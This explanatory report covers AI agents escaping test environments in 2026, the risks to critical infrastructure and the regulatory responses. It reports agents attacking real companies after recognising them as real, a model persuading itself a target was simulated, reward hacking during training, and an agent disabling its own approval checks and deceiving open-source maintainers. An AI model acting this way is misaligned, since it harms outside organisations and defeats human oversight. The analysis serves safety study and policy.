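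Each model was playing capture-the-flag, an exercise in which it breaks into a fictional network to find a flag. In its instructions, Anthropic said that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. But the environment did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the environment.

| Model | What it did | What it did when the target looked real |
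|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data | Recognised that the system was real in all four runs, but carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems ran, then used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company | Convinced itself that it was still in a simulation |
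| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, roughly three months before Anthropic found them. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had independently carried that risk, a developer that did 3,000 runs would have had a 12 percent chance of seeing at least one break-in. But four of the six runs used the same scenario, the one with the unlucky company name, so a developer that happened to choose it would have been much more likely to find the problem.

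In the Mythos 5 case, the model behaved badly when it thought it was in a test, which is the opposite of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Early in the run, it reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be wrong. It then decided the environment was staged, partly because the date on the systems was in 2026. A developer that tells its models that realistic targets are fake may give them a reason to ignore evidence that a target is real.

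In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This view has some merit, since Anthropic had given its models false information and had not told them which systems were off limits. By the end of August, it was also describing two alignment failures: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The later account is more convincing because a wrong instruction explains why Opus 4.7 started its attack, but not fully why it continued after recognising that its target was a real company.

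### Why training may produce this behaviour

Both companies suspect that training taught the models to cheat. During training, a model earns rewards for completing tasks, and if a task has a loophole, the model may earn a reward for using it. In one case OpenAI found, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received the reward. OpenAI's review showed that cheating became more common over the training runs behind the attack, and that in one of them agents increasingly probed the systems around them.

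This is only a correlation, but Anthropic tested the idea by training a model on 80 of its real training environments in which models could cheat. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training can cause such behaviour, but does not prove that flawed training caused the summer's incidents.

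Anthropic's account also shows how haste can produce these flaws. By spring 2026, the company was creating training environments faster than it could check them. In April, it froze changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use for problems such as loopholes, broken tasks and faulty settings. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. A developer that cannot accept a month's delay, or does not look for loopholes, would presumably train on more flawed environments.

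### The UK government's tests and cases from other developers

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, something similar happened at AISI. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had deliberately given agents internet access and disabled some of their safety filters. The agents were supposed to solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to Cyber Daily, AISI made 122 runs with several models, and in 10 of them an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5 and the other two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

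All this happened between 25 and 28 July. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm. On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and began investigating within an hour. It took about three days to notice, much less time than OpenAI or Anthropic took.

Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviours" in the agents, and that the severity went beyond what it had anticipated. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, points out that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. An agent with internet access and no stated limits might think it had permission, but missing instructions would not explain deception well.

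Agents went outside their limits in 8 percent of AISI's runs and 0.004 percent of the runs Anthropic reviewed. The figures are not comparable, because AISI included failed attempts and deliberately gave its agents internet access, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. They mainly show that the rate depends greatly on the set-up, so neither figure estimates the chance that an agent will malfunction in ordinary use.

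In another OpenAI case, an agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The files were on a live government service, so the case is closer to critical infrastructure than a break-in at a software company would be.

Chinese models also crossed boundaries. Moonshot's Kimi K3 left a test environment belonging to the UK government. Alibaba's Qwen models contacted Alibaba's servers, probably by accident. The Kimi case is more relevant because anyone can run an open-weight model in an environment far less secure than a government's. An accidental connection to a developer's servers is weak evidence of a model's goals, but it is a good reason to monitor where a model sends data.

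### Which incidents become public

Most of the disclosed cases involve leading developers: OpenAI and Anthropic above all, but also Google and Meta. It would be a mistake to conclude that these companies are more careless than others. The public learns of an incident only if it happens, someone detects it and someone discloses it. The expected number of public incidents is therefore

incidents × share detected × share disclosed

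Suppose a careful developer has 10 incidents, detects 80 percent of them and discloses 75 percent of those it detects, so the public hears of six. A risk-tolerant developer has 40 incidents, detects 20 percent and discloses 10 percent of those it detects, so the public can expect to hear of fewer than one. The second developer has four times as many incidents but looks much safer. Nobody knows the real numbers for any developer.

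The bias can also work in the other direction. Leading developers have the most capable models, and they run difficult hacking tests thousands of times with safeguards off. Anthropic notes that such tests favour persistence and creative ways around obstacles, so they are unusually likely to produce this behaviour. A less careful developer with a weaker model might have fewer break-ins only because its agents are not good enough at hacking. The 2026 record therefore cannot show whether risk-tolerant developers have more or fewer incidents.

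The attack that Hugging Face announced is very unlikely to have been a publicity stunt, because Hugging Face announced it before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible, and METR read the agents' transcripts. Some commentators wondered whether the companies had staged the incidents to show off their products, according to Pinsent Masons, and companies do benefit when people think their models are powerful.

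When an agent breaks into another organization's systems, the intrusion is more likely to become public because the victim can disclose it first, as Hugging Face did. Outsiders may never learn of an intrusion confined to the developer's own systems. OpenAI described the May and June intrusions in its August report, after the attack on Hugging Face led it to reconstruct what its agents had been doing. Those intrusions might well have stayed private if the agents had never reached Hugging Face.

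Even a published investigation covers only what the developer lets investigators see. OpenAI chose the dates and approved the questions for METR's inquiry, and could remove non-public information from the report. The review concentrated on the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026) and did not cover the warning signs in May or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and could not run the main model involved. METR says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its decisions about wording and redactions, but that it stands by its conclusions.

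Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Human investigators could not have read so much in the time available, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol do much of the reading, although agents based on that model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had been deceptive, though METR saw no specific sign of this.

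METR has called for broader independent investigations of such incidents. The Decoder reports that these would also examine whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether its training had rewarded the behaviour. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, which is a long time for a developer with rivals close behind, although a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

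The known failures happened at organisations with security teams, stored transcripts and staff who could read them. Anthropic still missed its break-ins for months, and searched for them only after OpenAI's disclosure. A developer that doesn't store transcripts could not do the same search, however many incidents it had.

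## How a malfunction could damage critical infrastructure

The agents that acted outside their permitted limits in 2026 took credentials, code and data, but none is reported to have stopped a pump or cut off a town's electricity. To cause that kind of harm, a malfunction has to reach operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as valves, pumps and circuit breakers. The equipment must then carry out a harmful command, and the effect must last long enough for people to go without something they need.

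A malfunction could reach critical infrastructure by three routes. An operator may put an agent in charge of the equipment, an agent may break in while working on something else, or bad code may arrive in an ordinary software update. All three routes have barriers, but Sienicki and Sienicki caution that knowing one route is blocked is little help in judging overall risk until someone has checked the other routes and the weaknesses they share.

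### An agent in charge of the equipment

A water company might let an AI agent run its pumps and tell it to keep electricity costs down. The agent might then let the storage tanks run low in the evening, when power is expensive, and refill them overnight. This could work for months. But if a water main burst on an evening when the tanks were nearly empty, part of the town would lose its supply, even though nobody had attacked the system and the agent had done what the company asked.

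The company had several chances to prevent this. It could have let the agent recommend pump schedules and left the decision to a person, or tested the agent in a simulation that included burst mains. It could have set the pump controllers to keep every tank at least half full, whatever the agent commanded. With a low-water alarm and a manual switch, staff could have refilled the tanks themselves. A pipe to a neighbouring company's network would have helped even if these other measures had failed.

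Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears. If an agent makes 500 recommendations a day and one in a thousand is dangerous, staff will see a dangerous one about every two days. After approving hundreds of safe ones, they may well stop reading closely. Operators also cannot override an action they don't know about. In August 2003, alarm software in an Ohio control room failed without the operators noticing. About two hours later, a blackout spread across parts of the United States and Canada, affecting about 50 million people, according to the official investigation.

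A fixed limit in a controller works even when staff are tired, but it usually protects one device at a time. An agent could start fifty pumps at once, each within its own limits, and overload the local grid. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" to AI. In complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly, small failures can combine into a catastrophe that nobody foresaw, even if every part seems to work as intended.

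Present agents occasionally exceed their authority. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which reviewers raised 34 higher-severity flags against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about one for every 1,600 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol had 73. In one case, Astra changed a script to bypass a safeguard on a live system. In another, it enabled every available action, turned off the approval requirement for each, and then scheduled an automated job. These tasks involved ordinary business software, but a water company faces a similar risk if its only barrier is an approval setting that the agent can change. A pressure-relief valve is safer because no software command can keep it shut.

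In December 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several other agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The agencies advise operators to keep people responsible for safety and to plan for the AI to fail. They also say that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions for operational technology.

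### An agent that breaks in while doing something else

An agent could damage a utility that has nothing to do with its task. Human testers have done it by accident. A gas company hired consultants to test its office network, according to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's guide to securing industrial control systems. The consultants strayed into a part of the network connected to the control system and locked that system up, and the company could not send gas through its pipelines for four hours. In another case, a routine scan for connected devices made a nine-foot robotic arm swing round. One of Anthropic's models scanned about 9,000 targets during its escape, so an agent might well hit a fragile controller without looking for one.

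To do more deliberate damage, an agent would normally have to get through several barriers:

| What the agent has to do | What could stop it |
|---|---|
| Reach the utility's network | A sealed test environment at the developer, and no unnecessary internet connections at the utility |
| Take over the office computers | Strong logins, repaired software, and a security team that notices intruders |
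| Cross into the control network | Separate networks, or a one-way link that lets readings out and nothing in |
| Send a command that the equipment obeys | Fixed limits in the controllers, and switches that only a person on site can operate |
| Keep the effect going | Manual operation, spare capacity and tested backups |

Agents have already got through the first barrier in real incidents. The best evidence on the second comes from Zero Energy, the simulated corporate network that GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into on every attempt. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes it as a network with no deliberately planted way in. The agents started with network access but no login details. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168 to gain administrator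 control of the company's research systems. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429 but also succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

In that test, a mistake in the router's settings let the agents disguise their connections as internal ones. They could then reach services that AISI had intended to keep out of direct reach, without first breaking into the outer machines. Anthropic's test environment had an internet connection for a similarly mundane reason. A utility that relies on separate networks has to check that they really are separate, because an agent may try every address while a human intruder might give up.

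A real utility would also have defences that Zero Energy lacked. AISI had left out a security team and turned off a Windows feature that helps protect passwords. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team.

Zero Energy simulates an office network, so breaking into it does not show that a model can operate a power station. Published results on industrial equipment are scarce. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that in May 2026 Claude Mythos became the first leading model to complete an attack on "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated industrial control system, succeeding in about three of ten attempts. The article marks its figures as unconfirmed. Even if they are right,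 three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 percent. The test also measures only whether a model can attack such a system when given that task, not how often it would do so unasked.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* treats malicious users and unauthorised action by the model itself as separate problems, and calls for safeguards against both. A filter that recognises a hacker's request may not stop an agent from taking unauthorised action when its user asked for something harmless.

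### Bad code in a shared program

Most programs contain components maintained by outside developers, often volunteers. Anyone who changes a popular component can therefore reach thousands of organisations without breaking into their systems. In a supply-chain attack, attackers exploit this by planting harmful code in a component or update that users then install. An accidental programming error can spread the same way.

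In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested whether the model would attempt a supply-chain attack without being asked. AISI instructed the agent only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. Other language models simulated everything the agent touched, so no real systems were at risk. AISI also switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, to see what GPT-6 Astra would try.

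Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the exercise in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It invented identities to deceive developers and sent harmful code to open-source projects. It also used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews by other developers, which are the main barrier to harmful code at this step.

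Astra often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. AISI then specified in the instructions that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack. Clearer instructions are therefore worth having, but are not a sufficient safeguard on their own.

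The 29.2 percent comes from a hacking exercise with OpenAI's normal safeguards off, so it is not the chance that Astra will attack a software project in ordinary use. AISI's main concern about its result is that the model may have noticed the simulation and behaved differently. The figure also depends on how easy the simulated developers were to fool. Astra had fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation that Socket describes, but did much worse than it in AISI's exercise. A developer that had checked only everyday tasks would have concluded that Astra, the newer model, was safer.

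Harmful code still has to get from the component into an infrastructure operator's machines. The publisher can test and sign each release and send it to a few customers first. The operator can try it on a spare machine and keep a copy of the old version. These checks sometimes fail for months. According to Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?*, attackers altered files on the update servers of AOMEI Backupper, a backup program, between April and July 2026. The attack was deliberate, but faulty code from an agent could spread through the same channel.

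### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Even without AI, a single mistake in an update can reach a very large number of machines. On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a routine configuration file to computers running its Falcon software. The file made Falcon try to read a 21st input value when it had only 20, so it read memory it should not have. Because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, this error crashed the whole computer.

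Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows devices crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. They included computers at airlines, hospitals, banks and emergency services, because large organisations are the main buyers of such software. CrowdStrike had released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later. But a computer that crashes whenever it starts cannot easily download a repair, so staff had to fix many of the machines by hand. By CrowdStrike's count, about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online on 29 July, ten days after the error.

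If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1 percent of the affected machines and waited for reports before sending it further, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later began releasing this kind of file in stages.

The CrowdStrike fault is a limited comparison for an AI malfunction. It appeared at once, did not resist repair and left physical equipment intact. Releasing updates in stages works well against such a fault, but would work badly against code that stays inactive until every stage is complete. An ASI pursuing a goal of its own might be able to write such code. No one has seen an AI system do that to a real update, so this part of the threat is an inference.

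### How a power cut reaches the water supply

Infrastructure systems depend on each other, so damage to one can spread. Suppose a malfunction cuts a town's power. Repair crews need R = 8 hours to restore it if their phones work. The phone masts have batteries for B = 4 hours, and without phones the work takes twice as long (k = 2). The crews finish half the job before the phones fail, and the power is off for

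T = B + k(R − B) = 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 hours

The water company cannot pump without electricity, but its tank holds enough water for 10 hours. The power returns after 12 hours, so the taps are dry for two. If the phone masts had six hours of battery, the power would return after 10 hours, just as the tank runs out. In this example, the cheapest way to protect the water supply is to install larger batteries in the phone masts, which the water company neither owns nor controls.

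The dependence can also be circular. If the local power station needs water for cooling, dry pipes delay its restart, which keeps the water pumps off for longer. Batteries, storage tanks and radios that need no phone network help because they give people time to break the cycle.

The example assumes that whatever caused the power cut has stopped. If a malfunctioning agent kept opening the circuit breakers, the crews would first have to cut it off from the controls. Something similar happened in Ukraine in December 2015, when human hackers opened breakers at three power companies and about 225,000 customers lost electricity. Staff went to the substations, switched to manual control and restored the supply within hours. They could do this because the companies still had people who knew how to operate the network by hand. An operator that automates those jobs away saves money in normal years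 but loses this safeguard against a long power cut.

### What AI had to do with the flaws of October 2026

Intrusions are easier when software has known, unrepaired flaws. Companies disclosed an extraordinary number of such flaws in October 2026, which some security professionals called "Black October". AI's role varied considerably from case to case.

Microsoft fixed 1,411 flaws on 13 October 2026, compared with just over 1,100 in all of 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Breaks Patch Tuesday Record Again with 1400+ CVEs* (2026) attributes the increase to Microsoft's own use of AI to search its products. Attackers were already exploiting one of the flaws. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) counts more than 4,000 Microsoft flaws disclosed in 2026, only 26 of which are in the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*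 (Markovic, 2026) reports that monthly disclosures across the industry doubled in 2026, and that half of the flaws AI discovered let an attacker run code remotely.

The most alarming disclosure was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs on about 70 percent of websites. Two groups used AI to find the flaws, which people had introduced long before. The company Calif used OpenAI's models, and Google's security firm Wiz used its own. Sundararajan notes in *Black October* that researchers had suspected such an attack was possible as early as 2004 but could not make one work. Technical details leaked before the repair was ready, and the repair did not cover older versions of PHP.

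*PHP2Shell & October's critical CVEs, two weeks on*, by the security company Hacktron, reports that attackers used the flaws to take control of 24 firewalls, two of them at an organisation affiliated with the US government. Many organisations use firewalls to keep networks apart, so a flaw in one can remove the barrier an operator relies on most. Investigators found signs of AI-assisted tools on the attackers' computers but no direct evidence that AI had written the attack. Hacktron also found that leading AI models could adapt the attack to a new target in hours, while the open models it tried could not.

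Another of the month's scares involved eMudhra, an Indian company that issues certificates computers use to check that a website is genuine. It had generated eight of its secret keys so badly that anyone could have worked them out since April 2025. One was the number 4. Browser makers blocked the certificates within three hours of the report. Nobody has confirmed any malicious use or shown that AI played a part.

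AI therefore caused much of the rise in disclosures and may have helped some attackers, but none of the October cases was an AI malfunction. Finding old flaws should make infrastructure safer once operators have repaired them. Haigh advises organisations to deal with weaknesses within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. However, the CrowdStrike failure is a reason to wait before installing a repair. Operators can partly reconcile the two by testing a repair on a few machines for about an hour, but they cannot install it that quickly on a control system that may not stop for months. Haigh advises taking old systems offline if nobody can repair or monitor them.

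### Physical damage so far

No autonomous AI malfunction has been publicly confirmed to have physically damaged a power grid, a water system or other critical infrastructure. AI malfunctions have done physical harm elsewhere. In 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The agents' break-ins of 2026 caused no known physical damage, and the supply-chain attacks and industrial-control results described above took place in simulations.

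The closest recent example of remote physical damage is a series of attacks by human hackers, who took over refrigeration controllers in supermarkets across Europe in October and November 2026. The first wave hit between about 350 and 700 shops in France, according to Hindustan Times' *Europe supermarket cyberattacks*. Freezers in Sweden and Estonia reached 50°C, and some French units caught fire. Shops threw away tons of food. The Korea Times' *European supermarket fridges got hacked. Again. Here's what to know* (2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI was involved.

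Hardly any of the barriers in the table were in place. The makers had designed the controllers for a technician standing in the shop, but owners had connected them to the internet, sometimes with the default password. Rival chains had bought the same Danish company's products, so one weakness exposed them all. A built-in limit that kept freezers from being set above 0°C would have prevented the worst of the damage. A butcher in Athens lost no meat when his unit jumped to 150°C, because staff noticed at the start of their shift and a technician regained control in two hours. He then switched off the unit's Wi-Fi.

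AI was probably involved in an attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions in late November. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, called it "AI-enabled" but did not say whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). The department described it as a deliberate attempt to gain access, which makes it misuse. As a precaution, the department took some online services down, but pensions and benefits continued to reach people (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

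The NCSC considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* stresses that this is a forecast. The forecast concerns criminals, and the same report contains no similar NCSC forecast about malfunctions.

The absence of a disaster so far is hard to interpret. If 300 agents had each run important equipment for a year without a serious failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1 percent per agent per year. But the number of agents running such equipment is not publicly known, and if few operators have let an agent run their equipment, the lack of disasters mostly reflects the operators' caution.

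## Measures that reach developers who do not volunteer

A water company can keep a faulty AI agent away from its pumps, but it cannot make the developer test the agent first. Governments can require tests, limit the supply of chips and models, and make developers pay for damage. Each measure reaches only some of the developers who would not act voluntarily.

### The EU's power to inspect and restrict models

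The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Developers of models that could cause large-scale harm must also evaluate them, search them for weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks. Publishing a model under an open licence does not exempt its developer from these duties, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The Act therefore mainly addresses the third link of the chain, missing evaluation.

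The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. A fine may not deter a developer that expects a large gain. For a company with a global turnover of $50 billion, a 3 percent fine is $1.5 billion. If the company expected to gain $5 billion by deploying early and saw a 50 percent chance of the full fine, its expected net gain would still be $4.25 billion. An order to withdraw the model is harder to treat as a business cost because it takes away the gain.

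The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* and on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models in use. The Commission has not named its recipients. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so that figure does not show how many developers were asked about safety. Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients. If a developer's answers are inadequate, the Commission's AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model.

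The office may not have enough people to do this often. The evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). METR used four researchers for 11 weeks to study one question at Anthropic, so 36 people could run nine studies of that size at once if they did nothing else.

The break-ins of summer 2026 are the first serious test of the law. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act exempts some research activities, and OpenAI did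 not intend to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, the law will be weakest during training and internal testing, when Hobbhahn thinks the danger already exists.

Other developers more clearly escape the Act, which does not cover models for purely military use and gives models released before August 2025 a transition period. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that alters someone else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals takes far less, so a company like Abliteration would probably not have a developer's duty to evaluate the altered model.

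### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

The United States has no comparable federal law, but three states have passed laws regulating leading developers. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

| Law or agreement | Whom it mainly covers | What it adds | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers offering general-purpose models in the EU | The regulator can evaluate a model and restrict access | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
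| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | A public safety plan, and incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | Incident reports within 72 hours, and regular reports on risks from in-house use | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | A yearly outside audit, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
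| White House Accord | Six companies that signed | An outside auditor and a board committee | None |

New York's reporting rule is the measure most relevant to models that a developer never releases. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that large developers must regularly submit summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, and that current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York has since adopted the same definition.

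Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that Illinois requires an annual independent audit, while California and New York do not. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the Illinois law does not require large developers to have a safety framework until 2028. The firm expects the three states' laws to work as a national standard in practice because companies deploy the same models nationwide.

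These laws make it harder to skip evaluation without anyone noticing, but they mostly let developers decide how much risk is acceptable. A company could publish a plan that allows deployment after inconclusive tests, follow it exactly and pass its audit. The fines are also small. A company with sales of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in about ten minutes. Publicity or the loss of customers who rely on the audits may cost it more.

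The laws could also bring out information that companies prefer to withhold. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers. New York's attorney general has set up a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and encourages AI employees to report problems, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). Employees who think a model is unsafe could then take their evidence to the state as well as to journalists. This may be one of the more useful parts of the laws, since an outside regulator is unlikely to find a hidden test result by itself.

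California's and New York's laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so small and efficient developers escape them. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek-V3 used about a thirtieth of that. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about two years. The threshold will probably still cover the largest training runs, but more and more developers could reach today's dangerous abilities without crossing it. New York's law may apply to a foreign developer because people use its model there, but the developer may ignore a fine if it has no office or assets in the United States.

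### The White House Accord

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, set up an internal team to check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

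The accord addresses malfunction more directly than many company policies, because it says models should not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways. It also covers xAI, which had received a failing safety grade two months earlier, but no Chinese or European developer. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor.

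Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim for their board committees to meet by then. Nobody outside the companies can yet judge how well any of this works. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes another voluntary measure, a June order that set up government review of leading models before release.

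Gan's model predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because every developer still gains as much as before by moving faster. The audits could make development safer at a given speed. The model's inputs are invented, and nobody has yet tested the prediction against what the companies do.

Companies that want to agree on a slower pace may run into competition law, which generally forbids rivals to restrict output together. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation, even where the companies would win. He surveys new laws that would protect such cooperation, and official guidance on what companies may already do, which could cover testing each other's models, sharing accident reports, and pausing together when a model crosses a danger threshold. Legal protection would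 help willing developers form an agreement, but an unwilling one could still refuse to join. Regulators would also have to check that companies were not using a "safety" agreement to keep prices high and newcomers out.

### When rivals restrain themselves

Two developers might slow down without any law or formal agreement if each expected the other to respond in kind. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies when this would be in their interest. In its model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the better of the two firms' AI systems stays at or below the level safety research has reached. Above that level, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

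Suppose a firm's profits grow at a rate a from its own progress at full speed and shrink at a rate b from its rival's. If both firms race, their profits grow at a − b. If both keep pace with safety research, profits grow at only g × (a − b). Let λ be the annual hazard of disaster when the firms are ahead of safety research, and assume that it stays constant. Starting level with each other and with safety research, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace only if

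λ ≥ (1 − g) × (a − b)

If racing makes profits grow by 20 percent a year and safety research advances at half its full speed, the hazard of disaster has to be at least 10 percent a year for the firms to choose restraint. At 9 percent, the chance of disaster within ten years would be about 59 percent, but both firms would still prefer to race because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if the firms also cared about the harm to others.

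Two firms may race even when both would benefit from restraint. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low, but that racing is no longer stable when the risk is high. The leading firm can limit the danger by pausing, at least until its rival catches up, and if the danger is great enough, it prefers this to a longer lead. At intermediate levels of risk, firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Faster safety research makes restraint easier but does not rule out a race, even when the research is very fast.

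A voluntary agreement has a better chance in the middle range than in Gan's model, where each developer picks one fixed pace and cannot react if a rival speeds up. If real companies can react, an agreement without penalties might still help by convincing each company that the others will hold back.

But firms can react only to what they see. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide new capabilities for a fixed time before deploying them. The longer a firm can hide them, the larger the lead it can build before its rival notices, and the more tempting it is to break the understanding. New York's reports on in-house models could reduce this secrecy, but they go to the state, so rivals may learn little from them.

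The model has only two firms, which face the same hazard and know what it is. Real developers disagree widely about the danger, and a high risk discourages racing only among those who believe it is high. In the example above, a developer that puts the hazard at 1 percent a year would race, and a rival that puts it at 30 percent could not remove the danger by pausing alone.

### Chips that let rivals check one another

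Fudenberg and Koh mention an open letter in which over 1,300 computer scientists asked the US government to support international work on tools for slowing the most advanced AI. One possible tool is a chip that lets outsiders verify how its owner has used it.

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It could confirm, for example, that a training run stayed below an agreed size or that the developer ran an agreed set of tests. Rivals could check this confirmation without relying on the developer's word. The processor could also enforce a rule by stopping the chip from doing forbidden work. If it only reported compliance, other countries would have to punish violations afterwards.

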